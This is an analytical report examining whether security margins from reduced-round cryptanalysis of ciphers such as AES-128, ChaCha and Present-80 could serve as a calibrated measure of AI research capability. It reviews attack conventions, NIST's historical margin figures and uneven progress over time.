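# Cryptanalytic Security Margins as a Measure of AI Research Capability

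## Rounds, attacks and the security margin

A block cipher is an algorithm that uses a secret key to encrypt data in fixed-length blocks. Anyone with the key can decrypt the output, which should look like random bits to everyone else. The most widely used block cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) selected in 2000. It encrypts 128 bits (16 bytes) at a time and comes in three versions, AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256, named for their key lengths in bits.

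Designers build such a cipher by repeating one fairly simple operation, called a round. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini describe a round of AES as four steps: replace each byte according to a fixed table, move the bytes to new positions, mix them in groups of four, and combine the result with material from the key. AES-128 uses ten rounds, AES-192 twelve and AES-256 fourteen.

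A single round hides very little, since changing one byte of the input changes only four bytes of the output. A second round spreads the change to all sixteen, but much regularity remains. Aumasson (2020) explains in *Too Much Crypto* that with fewer rounds, the relation between input and output tends to be simpler, and a pattern that an attacker can exploit is more likely to survive. Differential and linear cryptanalysis, two of the main families of attack, follow such patterns from round to round, and enough rounds will stop them.

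Designers use more rounds than the minimum needed to stop their own attacks, because a team's failure to break its own cipher is poor evidence that it is secure, and outsiders need years to supply better evidence. The extra rounds make the cipher slower, since a cipher with twice the rounds takes about twice as long to run. The designers of Serpent, one of the ciphers that competed to become AES, believed that 16 rounds were secure but specified 32, which made Serpent slow next to its rivals.

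### Attackers, goals and costs

The baseline for any attack is exhaustive search, which means trying every key. For a key of k bits, that takes up to 2^k encryptions, or 2^128 for AES-128. Cryptographers count a method as an attack if it succeeds with fewer operations than that, even if the number is still far beyond what any computer could perform. They usually fail against the full version of a good cipher, so they remove rounds until an attack works. This is called a reduced-round attack.

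Aumasson considers a reduced-round attack essentially a negative result, because the full cipher remains unbroken, but the adjustable number of rounds lets researchers present it as a success. He also thinks such papers are good news for a cipher's designers, because they show that capable people tried to break it. A cipher with no published attacks is more worrying, since that may only mean that nobody has tried.

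Cryptographers measure an attack by the time, data and memory it needs. Time is the amount of computation, which researchers count in AES encryptions when the target is AES. Data is the number of messages the attacker needs, and memory is the storage. All three are so large that cryptographers write them as powers of two and refer to the exponents as bits. A difference of one bit is a factor of two, so an attack that needs ten fewer bits of time takes about a thousandth of the computation.

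In 2013, Derbez, Fouque and Jean published an attack on seven rounds of AES-128 that takes about 2^99 time, 2^97 data and 2^98 blocks of memory. That memory is 2^102 bytes, about a billion times the hard-drive capacity that manufacturers shipped in 2016, which Aumasson puts at around 2^72 bytes. He also notes that the Bitcoin network was then performing about 2^74 hash computations every ten minutes. If an AES encryption took as much computation as one of those hashes, the network would need more than 600 years to finish the attack.

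This attack is theoretical because it is faster than exhaustive search but still too slow for anyone to ever run. The time required falls sharply with fewer rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives the time of the best attacks on AES as roughly 2^16 for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. An ordinary computer can do 2^16 encryptions almost instantly, so the five-round attack is practical and can be tested by running it.

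Attacks also differ in what they achieve. Key recovery is the stronger result, because whoever has the key can read everything encrypted with it. A distinguisher only tells the cipher apart from a random scrambling of the blocks. It decrypts nothing, though cryptanalysts often build key-recovery attacks around one. For years, the best AES distinguishers that work regardless of the key reached only six rounds. In May 2026, *Key-Independent Secret-Key Distinguisher for 7-Round AES* (Shin, Kim et al., 2026) presented one for seven rounds, with time, data and memory complexities of 2^126.2 each and a success rate of about 78%.

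Attacks also differ in what the attacker may see and do. In the known-plaintext setting, the attacker has some messages and their encryptions but did not choose the messages. In the chosen-plaintext setting, the attacker picks the messages and gets them encrypted under the secret key. Most work on AES assumes chosen plaintexts, on the reasoning that a cipher which survives a powerful attacker will survive a weak one. Sun, List and Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks*, list chosen-plaintext attacks on seven rounds of AES-128 going back to 2000, while the best attack with random known plaintexts had reached only six rounds for more than a decade. They present a seven-round known-plaintext attack, but it takes 2^118.1 time, about 19 bits more than the 2013 attack.

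The related-key setting is even more generous to the attacker, who sees encryptions under several keys that differ in some known way. Related-key attacks reach all 14 rounds of AES-256, while single-key attacks reach nine. *Improved Single-Key Attacks on 8-round AES* calls the single-key model more standard and notes that not everyone accepts the related-key model as valid. A round count therefore means little unless the reader knows which setting it applies to.

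### The margin, worked for AES-128

The security margin is the share of a cipher's rounds that no published attack reaches. If the cipher has R rounds and the best published attack reaches r of them, the margin is (R − r)/R. AES-128 has ten rounds and the best attacks reach seven, so its margin is 30%.

That figure excludes biclique attacks, as cryptographers do when they say attacks reach seven rounds of AES-128. Biclique attacks recover the key of the full ten-round cipher in 2^126.18 time, so counting them would put the margin at zero. They are close to exhaustive search with some of the work shared between keys. Their time is less than two bits below 2^128, and Aumasson argues that in practice they would take more work than plain exhaustive search.

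The 30% margin has not changed in 26 years. The oldest seven-round attack in the tables of Sun and colleagues dates from 2000 and needs nearly every one of the 2^128 possible blocks. The 2013 attack cut the time to 2^99. In July 2026 Nasr and Carlini, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, published a version that a language model had found. It takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts. That summer Bao, Guo and colleagues also made the 2013 attack more efficient in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (2026). None of these attacks reaches an eighth round, so the margin does not reflect the improvements.

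The attack does not put anyone's data at risk. Nasr and Carlini's version needs 2^105 chosen blocks under a single key. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a plain-language walkthrough of the result, just transmitting those blocks at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years.

### Where the convention came from

NIST opened the competition for AES in 1997, when the 56-bit keys of the older Data Encryption Standard were becoming vulnerable to exhaustive search. It accepted fifteen candidates the next year, but they were hard to compare because NIST had not specified how much strength a candidate should trade for speed. Some teams had added extra rounds for security, while others had used fewer rounds to keep their ciphers fast.

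Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, proposed a remedy at a conference in Rome in March 1999. *Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference* (Dworkin, 1999) reports that he estimated the "minimal secure rounds" for each candidate, the smallest number of rounds at which people believed it safe from any attack better than exhaustive search. He then added two rounds to each estimate and compared the speeds of the resulting hypothetical ciphers. Serpent came second in this comparison, although it was not among the five fastest candidates in the ordinary speed surveys.

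An audience member objected that two extra rounds can add a lot of safety in one cipher and little in another, and Biham conceded the difficulty. Asked about his figure for the candidate CAST-256, he admitted that he might have misremembered its source, and added that he knew of attacks on more than 20 rounds that he had not published. His minimal number of secure rounds therefore rested partly on private knowledge and partly on guesswork.

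*Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999), NIST's account of how it chose five finalists, gives a simpler alternative to Biham's approach: the greatest number of rounds that an existing attack reaches, with none added. The definition above follows this alternative. NIST gave such margins "some consideration" but warned that they were approximate at best. Its percentages are not directly comparable with the 30% for AES-128, because NIST divided the surplus by the minimal number of rounds rather than the total. In its report, a 12-round cipher whose minimal number is ten has a margin of 20%.

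Experts disagree about how large the margin should be. Bruce Schneier, who helped design the AES finalist Twofish, gave the best-known rule in *Another New AES Attack*, a 2009 post on his blog Schneier on Security. He proposed that if n rounds of a cipher can be broken, it should have 2n or 3n rounds, which gives a margin of 50% to 67%. Attacks could reach seven rounds of AES-128, so it would need 14 to 21, and Schneier suggested 16. Eleven years later, Aumasson looked at the same literature and recommended nine. He argues that attacks on well-studied ciphers improve for a while and then hit diminishing returns, so most of the spare rounds only waste time and energy. The two disagree mostly about how far future attackers will get, rather than what attackers had already achieved, and a round count cannot settle that.

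### The proposal

The discussion so far concerns the strength of ciphers. The proposal this report evaluates uses the same scale to measure the attacker. If AI systems do the cryptanalysis, the number of rounds they can attack and the resources they need should give some indication of how good they are at research.

Fluri and colleagues come closest to making this case. They built a benchmark largely on weakened ciphers and call progress on its harder parts a "hard-to-game capability signal". Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, whose models such a signal would measure, but that doesn't affect whether their reasons are sound. Ciphers have exact specifications, and cryptographers also define success exactly, through a security game, a formal contest that the attacker wins by, for example, recovering a hidden key. A practical attack either wins this game or fails, so no human has to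 judge the result.

When extended from one benchmark to the published record, the argument is that results in this field are public, graded and checkable. The best known attack on each major cipher is in the open literature, so a newcomer's result can be compared with it. Rounds and bits measure degrees of success, whereas an open problem in mathematics is often just solved or unsolved. Other people can also test the claimed result.

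Automatic checking is less useful here than it sounds, because it works only for practical attacks, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge, and the record attack on AES-128 is theoretical. If an AI system beat the best human work, its attack would also be impossible to run in practice, so somebody would have to read the argument and test its parts.

Companies already report AI results on this scale. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that AI-assisted research had extended a statistical test against a weakened version of the cipher AEGIS-128L to four rounds. According to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026), the test covers twice as many rounds as earlier published work and needs only 65,536 encryptions. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier described the benchmark results as early but added that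 "this is definitely something to watch".

Whether the scale can be used this way depends partly on its calibration. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attack on the lightweight cipher Present-80 leaves two of 31 rounds untouched, and the best seven-round attack on ChaCha leaves 13 of 20. It is far from clear that a further round represents the same amount of progress on both ciphers, or that Meta's two extra rounds represent more progress than the roughly eight bits that Nasr and Carlini gained without adding a round.

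It is hard to fake a win in a security game, but the reported security margin could still be gamed, because the people who report a result choose the cipher, the attack setting, the goal and how to count the resources used. An attack that a model seems to discover may also have been in its training data.

The last question is what success would show about research on anything other than ciphers, and even a perfectly calibrated round count that could not be faked would not answer it. A system could become very good at work with an exact target and many published techniques, yet remain mediocre at research where nobody can say in advance what a solution looks like.

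## What counts as an attack when the margin is computed

The 30% margin for AES-128 depends on conventions about what counts as an attack, and other reasonable conventions put it at 40%, 20% or zero. The figures differ because the conventions lead to different counts of how many of the ten rounds the best attack reaches. They specify what an attack must achieve, what access to the cipher it may assume, how many resources it may use, and by how much it must beat exhaustive search.

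### Goals and keys

Cryptographers who say that attacks reach seven rounds of AES-128 usually mean key recovery. Counting distinguishers that work against a secret key would not change that number, since the best of them now reach seven rounds too. In the known-key setting, however, the attacker already has the key and only points out some regularity in the cipher. Aumasson mentions a known-key distinguisher for up to 12 rounds of AES, two more than AES-128 has, and remarks that nobody seems concerned. Such results don't help anyone read an encrypted message, but they can matter when engineers use a block cipher to build a hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint and has no secret key.

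Even attacks with weak goals have influenced designs. The hash function Keccak, which became the standard SHA-3, originally had 18 rounds. Its designers increased this to 24 after other researchers found a "zero-sum" distinguisher for all 18, a way to choose inputs whose outputs add up to zero. Aumasson, who had published such distinguishers himself, calls them "arguably the most contrived and meaningless type of attack ever". When he wrote, practical collision attacks, which find two inputs with the same output, reached only five rounds of standard SHA-3.

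The choice between one secret key and several related keys makes a much larger difference. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021), a survey for NIST, lists two attacks on ten of the 14 rounds of AES-256. The single-key attack takes 2^253 time, and the related-key attack takes 2^45, which is well within the reach of ordinary hardware. *Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) presents a related-key attack on all 14 rounds that takes 2^99.5 time and works for every key, so AES-256 has no margin in that setting. With a single key, its margin is 36%, the figure people usually quote, if the best attack reaches nine rounds, and 29% if the ten-round attack counts. The ten-round attack saves only three bits over exhaustive search, but Mouha seems to count it, because he puts the margin of AES at three or four rounds depending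 on the key size.

Mouha treats the single-key setting as the normal one for computing a margin, though he notes that some applications may need a different one. Generating keys at random is enough to prevent related-key attacks. He warns that a careless definition of "related" would allow attacks that work on every block cipher.

### The cost ceiling

A method usually counts as an attack only if it is faster than exhaustive search, which takes longer with a longer key. According to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000), the best attacks on Serpent at the time reached six, eight or nine of its 32 rounds, depending on the key size. Its margin was therefore 81% with a 128-bit key but 72% with a 256-bit key. The margin was lower with the longer key because slower methods counted as attacks, not because the cipher was weaker.

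Another option is to count only attacks that somebody could run. Fluri and colleagues treat anything above 2^60 time as infeasible. That limit excludes the seven-round attacks on AES-128 but keeps the six-round attack, so the margin is 40%. This rule would suit automatic checking, but it would exclude the most notable AI result on AES so far, the more efficient seven-round attack of July 2026.

Neither ceiling accounts for memory or data. Exhaustive search needs very little of either and is easy to divide among many processors. Nechvatal and colleagues concluded that most of the reduced-round attacks known in 2000 were arguably harder to carry out than exhaustive search, even though they needed fewer operations. Aumasson gives the example of an attack on a 128-bit key that takes 2^100 time and 2^99 units of memory. Somebody with the resources to build that much memory could instead build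 2^28 processors (about 270 million), which would complete an exhaustive search in the same 2^100 time. He concedes that a processor costs more than a unit of memory, but 2^28 is far smaller than 2^99.

His example is close to the 2013 attack on seven-round AES-128 in both time and memory. If cryptographers counted memory in this way, that attack would be less efficient than exhaustive search and would no longer support the figure of seven rounds.

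### Beating exhaustive search by a factor of three

In August 2011, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger presented the first single-key attacks on all the rounds of AES in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*. The attacks take 2^126.2 time for AES-128, 2^189.7 for AES-192 and 2^254.4 for AES-256, which is three to five times faster than exhaustive search. On the slides for their talk, they joked that AES-128 might be renamed "AES-126". They also said that the attacks did not threaten the practical use of AES.

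The Register (2011) called AES "broken" in its headline about the news, and outraged readers wrote in. The publication replied that in cryptography a cipher is broken if any attack on it is faster than brute force. By that definition, the headline was right and the margin of AES has been zero since 2011.

One reason to leave biclique attacks out of the count, given by Mouha, is that they still try every key and only skip some of the rounds for each, so they can never gain more than a small constant factor. If time is measured in elementary operations rather than full encryptions, he argues, they do not reduce the cipher's strength. Another reason is that *What is the effective key length for a block cipher* (Huang and Lai, 2014) extended the idea to every practical block cipher. If gains that small counted, no cipher would have a margin, and the scale would be useless. Mouha agrees that slight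 improvements on exhaustive search are always possible, but he still thinks biclique attacks on AES reveal a weakness, because they gain more than the improvements that work on every cipher.

Aumasson's reason, that biclique attacks would take more resources than exhaustive search in practice, is less convincing. In *Better than Brute-Force*, Bogdanov, Kavun and colleagues (2012) designed hardware for both methods on the same type of reprogrammable chip. The biclique version tested 945 million keys per second on each chip, against 526 million for an optimised exhaustive search. This made it 1.8 times as fast, close to the theoretical 2.2 for the variant they used, which needs only 16 chosen plaintexts. The saving appears to be real, but it doesn't make the attack practical, since a cluster of 128 such chips would need roughly 10^20 years to try every key.

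The line between an attack and a well-programmed exhaustive search may not be sharp. In *Fast Software Encryption Attacks on AES*, Gstir and Schläffer compared three programs for AES-128: a plain search, an optimised search and a biclique attack. They describe all three as exhaustive key searches. Both the optimised search and the biclique attack avoid recomputing the whole cipher for each key.

Requiring attacks to save a minimum number of bits could avoid arguments about techniques, but the margin of AES-128 then depends heavily on the minimum chosen. Mouha lists a later biclique attack on all ten rounds that takes 2^125.87 time, a saving of 2.1 bits, and the original biclique paper includes an attack on eight rounds that saves 3.0 bits. With a minimum of two bits, the margin is still zero. It rises to 20% with a minimum of three bits and to the familiar 30% with four. Anyone using the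 scale therefore has to fix the rule before looking at the result.

### NIST's figures for the finalists

NIST had to make all of these choices in 2000, when it chose Rijndael from five finalists to become AES. Nechvatal and colleagues considered a published "safety factor", the ratio of a cipher's full number of rounds to the largest number anyone had attacked, but decided not to rely on any single figure. They used the raw counts as a "first approximation" and assessed each finalist in words. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

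| Finalist | Rounds reached by 2000 | Margin | NIST's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 11 of 16, 21 of 32, 7 of 18 or 5 of 16 | 31%, 34%, 61% or 69% | High |
| RC6 | 12, 14 or 15 of 20 | 40%, 30% or 25% | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 6 or 7 of 10 | 40% or 30% | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 192-bit key | 7 of 12 | 42% | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 7, 8 or 9 of 14 | 50%, 43% or 36% | Adequate |
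| Serpent | 6, 8 or 9 of 32 | 81%, 75% or 72% | High |
| Twofish | 6 of 16 | 63% | High |

MARS has four margin figures because it wraps 16 rounds that use the key in 16 mixing rounds that do not, and it was unclear which rounds should count. NIST called the margin high on any of the four. The lowest is 31%, yet NIST rated Rijndael with a 256-bit key only "adequate" at 36% to 50%, so the ratings did not follow from the percentages alone. The ratings did not decide the competition either, since Rijndael won with a lower rating than three of its rivals.

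The figure for Twofish is less reliable than it looks. Both six-round attacks came from the cipher's own designers, and neither would count under the rules that give AES-128 a margin of 30%, because one assumed related keys and the other took as long as exhaustive search. NIST knew of no outsider who had attacked a version of Twofish weakened only by removing rounds, so the cipher's high margin may partly reflect a lack of attention. Nechvatal and colleagues warned that in a short evaluation, the measure is biased against ciphers that attract more scrutiny, for instance because they look simple to analyse or resemble older designs. It also favours ciphers with novel defences that nobody has had time to test.

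Their more basic reservation was that a cipher with fewer rounds is a different algorithm, and a cipher could be secure with n rounds even if it can be broken with n − 1. They still thought it prudent to look at the margin, since cryptanalysts routinely build on reduced-round attacks, but they called the assessment of any unbroken cipher "largely guesswork".

NIST also excluded attacks that nobody had yet produced. For example, one paper described a property of eight rounds of MARS and implied that it would typically lead to an attack on a couple more rounds, but NIST did not count the implied attack.

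### Aumasson's four grades

Aumasson would rather ask how bad an attack is than whether it counts. He sorts ciphers into four grades according to the attacks on them:

- Analyzed: the attack exploits the cipher's structure but is less efficient than a generic method such as exhaustive search. His example takes 2^100 time and 2^80 memory against a 128-bit key.
- Attacked: the attack is better than any generic method on paper but remains practically impossible, such as one that takes 2^220 time against a 256-bit key.
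- Wounded: the attack is in a "danger zone" where further improvements could make it practical soon. His example takes 2^100 time.
- Broken: somebody could realistically carry out the attack now or in the near future, as with one that takes 2^80 time.

Only the last two grades might give users a reason to change ciphers. The examples for Analyzed and Wounded have the same time, 2^100, and differ only in memory, so the grades take memory into account, unlike the usual convention. Aumasson meant them for whole ciphers, but one can also apply them to reduced-round versions. Seven-round AES-128 then looks only Analyzed, based on the 2013 attack.

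The grades are useful for deciding whether to replace a cipher, but they are too coarse to measure research progress. An attack on a 256-bit key could improve from 2^220 to 2^150 time, an enormous advance, and the cipher would still be graded Attacked.

### Seven ciphers on one scale

Fluri and colleagues list the best attacks on seven well-studied ciphers. For each cipher, they chose the version with the most rounds that has a published nontrivial attack, provided that the attack is impractical to run. The last column below gives the key length minus the exponent of the attack time.

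| Cipher | Rounds reached | Margin | Exhaustive search | Attack time | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 30% | 2^128 | 2^99 | 29 |
| ChaCha | 7 of 20 | 65% | 2^256 | 2^148.2 | 107.8 |
| Katan-32 | 124 of 254 | 51% | 2^80 | 2^76 | 4 |
| Present-80 | 29 of 31 | 6% | 2^80 | 2^78.87 | 1.1 |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 of 32 | 28% | 2^64 | 2^61.84 | 2.2 |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 of 22 | 36% | 2^64 | 2^60.58 | 3.4 |
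| Skinny-64/64 | 17 of 32 | 47% | 2^64 | 2^61.8 | 2.2 |

Present-80 has the smallest margin, at two rounds, but the attack that sets this margin is only 2.2 times faster than trying every key. Three processors trying keys in parallel would finish before one processor running the attack, and they would not need its 2^71 memory. The attack also requires 2^63.93 encrypted blocks, about 95% of all possible 64-bit blocks. Someone with the complete list could decrypt any message by looking up its blocks, without the key.

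The biclique attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 saves 2.1 bits, while the attack used for Present-80's margin saves only 1.1. People who quote margins of 30% for AES and 6% for Present are therefore excluding biclique attacks because of how they work, not because they save too little. A minimum saving of two bits would disqualify the Present-80 attack, and a minimum of three would also disqualify those on Simon and Skinny. With a minimum of five, only the attacks used for the AES and ChaCha margins would remain, and the margins of the other five ciphers would depend on attacks that reach fewer rounds.

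Small savings are common at the frontier because each extra round adds to the computation an attack needs, and cryptanalysts can keep adding rounds until almost no saving is left. AES and ChaCha are exceptions, where even a large saving has not been enough to extend the attack by a full round. The AES figure predates the July 2026 attack, which would raise the saving to between 37 and 39 bits.

Even this table involves discretionary choices. Fluri and colleagues left out a more expensive attack on 7.5 rounds of ChaCha because seven rounds were simpler to implement. Including it would lower the margin from 65% to 62.5%. Under Aumasson's grades, the five ciphers with 64-bit or 80-bit keys count as Broken even without any cryptanalysis, because exhaustive search takes at most 2^80 time. He acknowledges this limitation, since some applications need no more security than that.

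### Errors in the published attacks

When an attack is only slightly faster than exhaustive search, a small error in its analysis can erase the advantage. If the analysis of the Present-80 attack understates its running time by a factor of 2.2, the attack is no faster than exhaustive search. The 2013 attack on AES-128 would still be faster even if its running time were understated by a factor of 500 million. Nobody can run either attack to check its running time.

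Some published analyses have been wrong. The designers of Twofish reported an attack on nine of its 16 rounds in their original specification, using partly chosen and related keys, and later explained why it does not work. Until then, anyone who counted attacks using such keys would have put the margin at 44% instead of 63%. Nechvatal and colleagues also report that an error in a published linear analysis of RC5, the predecessor of RC6, went unnoticed for three years, even though RC5 is a seemingly simple cipher.

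Mistakes seem to be especially common in impossible differential attacks, which rule out keys by looking for changes that the cipher can never produce. In *Scrutinizing and Improving Impossible Differential Attacks*, Boura, Naya-Plasencia and Suder (2014) write that researchers have found mistakes in many applications of the technique, and attribute them to its "high technicality". They derived general formulas for the complexity of such attacks and applied them to four ciphers, including Simon. In *Accurate Estimate of the Advantage of Impossible Differential Attacks*, Blondeau (2017) re-examined the statistical model that cryptanalysts use to estimate how many bits of the key such an attack finds. The attack's running time depends on that estimate, so a flaw in the model could affect many published figures.

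The published complexity of a sound attack can still be unreliable. Aumasson helped write a 2008 paper that gave the time of an attack on seven-round ChaCha as 2^247, and he now says that the exponent "was an approximation". For a 2016 improvement of that attack, he says the unit of time is unclear. Aumasson and Mouha cite the same 2017 paper for the 12-round known-key distinguisher on AES, but Aumasson gives its complexity as around 2^82 and Mouha as 2^66, perhaps because they are counting different things. That 16-bit gap is larger than the saving in five of the seven rows above. Mouha warns that the attacks he lists are not necessarily comparable, because researchers compute complexity in different ways and the success rates may differ.

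These cases don't establish how often published attacks are wrong, but they affect how to judge an AI system against the record. A system that broke as many rounds as a correct analysis allows would appear to fall short of a flawed attack that claimed one more. If a system improved on the published attack on Present-80 by half a bit, a referee would first have to check that both complexities were in the same unit.

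## Whether one more round always means the same progress

Two results that each add one round can differ enormously in how much research they took. The difficulty of breaking one more round depends on whether it is the sixth or the seventh, whether the cipher is AES or Katan, and whether the year is 2000 or 2026. The round count is therefore not a calibrated scale, on which equal steps would stand for roughly equal amounts of research difficulty.

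### Within one cipher

The sixth round of AES raises the time of the best attack from about 2^16 to 2^40, a factor of about 17 million. The seventh raises it to 2^100, a further factor of about a billion billion. Fluri and colleagues, who quote these times, add that many schemes suddenly become trivial to break when weakened past a threshold.

AES-256 gives some idea of how much harder later rounds are to attack, because an attack on it can take far more than 2^128 time and still beat exhaustive search. Attacking seven rounds takes about 2^99 time, much the same as for AES-128. Cryptanalysis Zoo, a database of published attacks, lists a time of 2^156 for eight rounds. The best nine-round attack in the tables of Sun and colleagues takes about 2^197. The eighth round therefore adds about 57 bits to the attack time, and the ninth adds about 41.

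If an eighth round also added 57 bits for AES-128, the total would be 28 bits above exhaustive search and the result wouldn't count as an attack. The comparison is rough, since the versions of AES derive their round keys differently. But it suggests why the number of AES-128 rounds that can be attacked has not increased. Cryptanalysts could cut a couple of dozen bits from the total and still not have an attack on an eighth round.

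Some of the unevenness comes from comparing different kinds of attack. Aumasson describes a 2018 attack that uses only modest amounts of data. It takes 2^21.5 time on five rounds, 2^80 on six and 2^146.3 on seven, so the sixth round adds 58 bits rather than 24. The times change even more when the attacker has very little data. Cryptanalysis Zoo lists two attacks on four rounds of AES-128 from the same 2012 paper. One uses ten chosen plaintexts and takes about 2^43 time. The other uses only two and takes 2^103, which is more than an attack on seven rounds takes with 2^97 plaintexts.

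Bits of computation don't measure research difficulty either, and the dates of the attacks may be better evidence of how hard each round was to break. According to Aumasson, the designers of AES described a six-round attack themselves when they submitted the cipher in 1998. Other cryptanalysts reached seven rounds two years later, and nobody has reached eight since.

### From one cipher to another

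A round does not represent the same amount of progress in every cipher, because designers choose which operations to repeat. An AES round replaces all 16 bytes of the block, while a round of Katan-32 computes two new bits and shifts the other 30 along, so replacing the whole block takes well over a dozen rounds. Katan therefore needs 254 rounds, compared with ten for AES-128. Dividing the attack times that Fluri and colleagues list by the rounds reached gives an average of 0.6 bits per round for Katan-32, 14 for AES-128 and 21 for ChaCha. On these averages, a model that extended the Katan record by ten rounds would have made less progress than one that extended the AES record by one.

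Averages also obscure how much the added difficulty varies from round to round. When Aumasson surveyed the field, the best attacks on ChaCha took 2^16 time for five rounds and 2^116 for six. That 100-bit increase is about four times the increase for the sixth round of AES.

The difficulty of breaking one more round depends as much on how closely a cipher has been studied as on its design. The first people to study a cipher try the standard techniques and break as many rounds as those allow. Later researchers must beat a record that already includes their predecessors' best ideas. The next round of a famous cipher has survived many attempts, whereas nobody may have tried to break the next round of an obscure one. Fluri and colleagues think that some schemes in their benchmark that left NIST competitions early could plausibly have practical attacks that nobody has looked for. They add that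 techniques invented since then may break old designs. Aumasson notes that some candidates were disqualified from the SHA-3 competition partly because they had received too little cryptanalysis.

Researchers have studied chosen-plaintext attacks on AES heavily but neglected known-plaintext attacks. Sun and colleagues explain that attacks have focused on reaching as many rounds as possible, which made chosen data the standard assumption. Their known-plaintext attacks gained at least one round on all three versions of AES, mostly by adapting existing types of chosen-plaintext attack. One extra round is therefore a modest result with known plaintexts, but it would be a major one with chosen plaintexts.

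Meta's result on AEGIS-128L may be another case where the extra rounds were easy to gain. The earlier test covered half as many rounds and, EconoTimes reports, needed the entire set of permitted inputs rather than a few tens of thousands. When a new result doubles the number of rounds and needs so many fewer inputs, earlier researchers had probably left a lot undone. The result is also hard to compare with results on AES because each round of AEGIS-128L runs eight AES rounds in parallel.

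### Over time

According to Nasr and Carlini, attacking seven-round AES-128 took 2^116 time in 2010. An attack published in 2013 reduced that by a factor of 2^17, and their own attack, 13 years later, reduced it by a further factor of 2^8 to 2^10.

They also call the 2010 attack, which takes 2^116, the first on seven-round AES-128 to beat exhaustive search, but other lists disagree. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Jean, Derbez and Fouque, 2012) gives a 2008 attack that takes 2^117.2 and another from 2010 that takes 2^110.2, so the 2^116 attack was not the best of its year either. It matters because the 2013 and 2026 attacks build on its technique, but the actual records are a better starting point for measuring the pace of human progress. Measured from those, the gains are 7 bits from 2008 to 2010, 11 bits from 2010 to 2013, and 8 to 10 bits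 over the next 13 years.

Other versions of AES followed different patterns. The time to attack six rounds fell by a factor of 2^28 in two years, from 2^72 in 1998 to 2^44 in 2000, and then by a factor of about 2^4 over the next 24 years. *Partial Sums Meet FFT* (Dunkelman, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reduced the time to about 2^40 and describes the 2000 attack as the record until then.

Progress against eight-round AES-192 instead sped up, with the attack time falling by 16 bits in ten years and then by 32 bits in three. *Improved Single-Key Attacks on 8-round AES* describes the attack known since 2000 as extremely marginal, because it was only 16 times faster than exhaustive search. That corresponds to 2^188 time. Jean and colleagues list 2^172 for the 2010 attack, and Cryptanalysis Zoo lists 2^140 for one from 2013.

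Progress in cryptanalysis seems to come in bursts, when somebody introduces a technique that others can refine, so there is no steady human pace against which to measure an AI system. A new result may look impressive or ordinary depending on which burst or lull it is compared with. A system working in 2026 can also draw on every technique published since 2000, so reaching the seventh round of AES-128 today would take much less originality than it did in 2000.

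### Whether attacks have levelled off

In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson expects attacks to hit diminishing returns once researchers have done the serious differential analysis. He bases this on the history of several algorithms up to 2019. If he is right, a further advance on a mature target would be strong evidence of ability, because people would have exhausted the easy improvements.

Aumasson wrote that attacks on AES had improved "but not considerably". One of his comparisons understates the change. He says the time to attack seven rounds fell from 2^155 in 2000, for a 192-bit key, to 2^146, an improvement of nine bits, but Jean and colleagues list a seven-round attack on AES-192 that takes time 2^99, an improvement of 56 bits. Aumasson may have meant only attacks that need little data, since the 2^146 attack uses 2^30 chosen plaintexts and the faster one uses 2^99.

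He reported that the estimated time of the seven-round attack on ChaCha fell from 2^248 in 2008 to 2^235 in 2019, through refined analysis of the same technique. He saw no meaningful progress on the hash function BLAKE2 since a 2011 analysis of its predecessor. The number of rounds that attacks on BLAKE2 cover depends heavily on the goal. For the 12-round version, the best attack that finds an input for a given output of the hash function itself covers 2.75 rounds, while a distinguisher on its core component covers 8.5.

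For SHA-3, he gives only the status in 2019, not a comparable history. The five-round collision attacks took 40 hours on graphics processors for the 224-bit version and 473 hours for the 256-bit version. Attacks that find an input for a given output reached four rounds and were far from practical.

Later results on AES mostly agree with him. Since 2019, the time needed to attack six rounds has fallen by about four bits and the time for seven by eight to ten, but no attack has reached an eighth round. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) called the July 2026 attack noteworthy because new results on AES are rare, but "totally not a surprise". He thought it was perhaps more significant that the model had found nothing stronger.

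Progress on ChaCha, by contrast, sped up after 2019. The 2025 attack on seven rounds that Fluri and colleagues list takes 2^148.2 time, about 87 bits less than Aumasson's figure for 2019. In the previous 11 years, the time had fallen by only 13 bits. Part of the recent drop may have come from using more data, since the data exponent rose from 96 to 127.7, although the two figures may not be in the same unit. Attacks now reach 7.5 rounds, only half a round more than before, and all of them remain impossible to run. Aumasson's advice that eight rounds of ChaCha are enough has therefore held up so far. But the slow progress before 2019 was a very poor guide to how much attacks on seven rounds could still improve.

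### Four ways to keep score

The table applies four possible scores to the record attacks on seven-round AES-128. The practical column uses Fluri and colleagues' time limit of 2^60.

| Year | Share of rounds reached | Time for seven rounds | Most rounds attackable in practice | Years since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70% | Just under 2^128 | 6 | – |
| 2008 | 70% | 2^117.2 | 6 | 8 |
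| 2010 | 70% | 2^110.2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2013 | 70% | 2^99 | 6 | 3 |
| 2026 | 70% | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | 6 | 13 |

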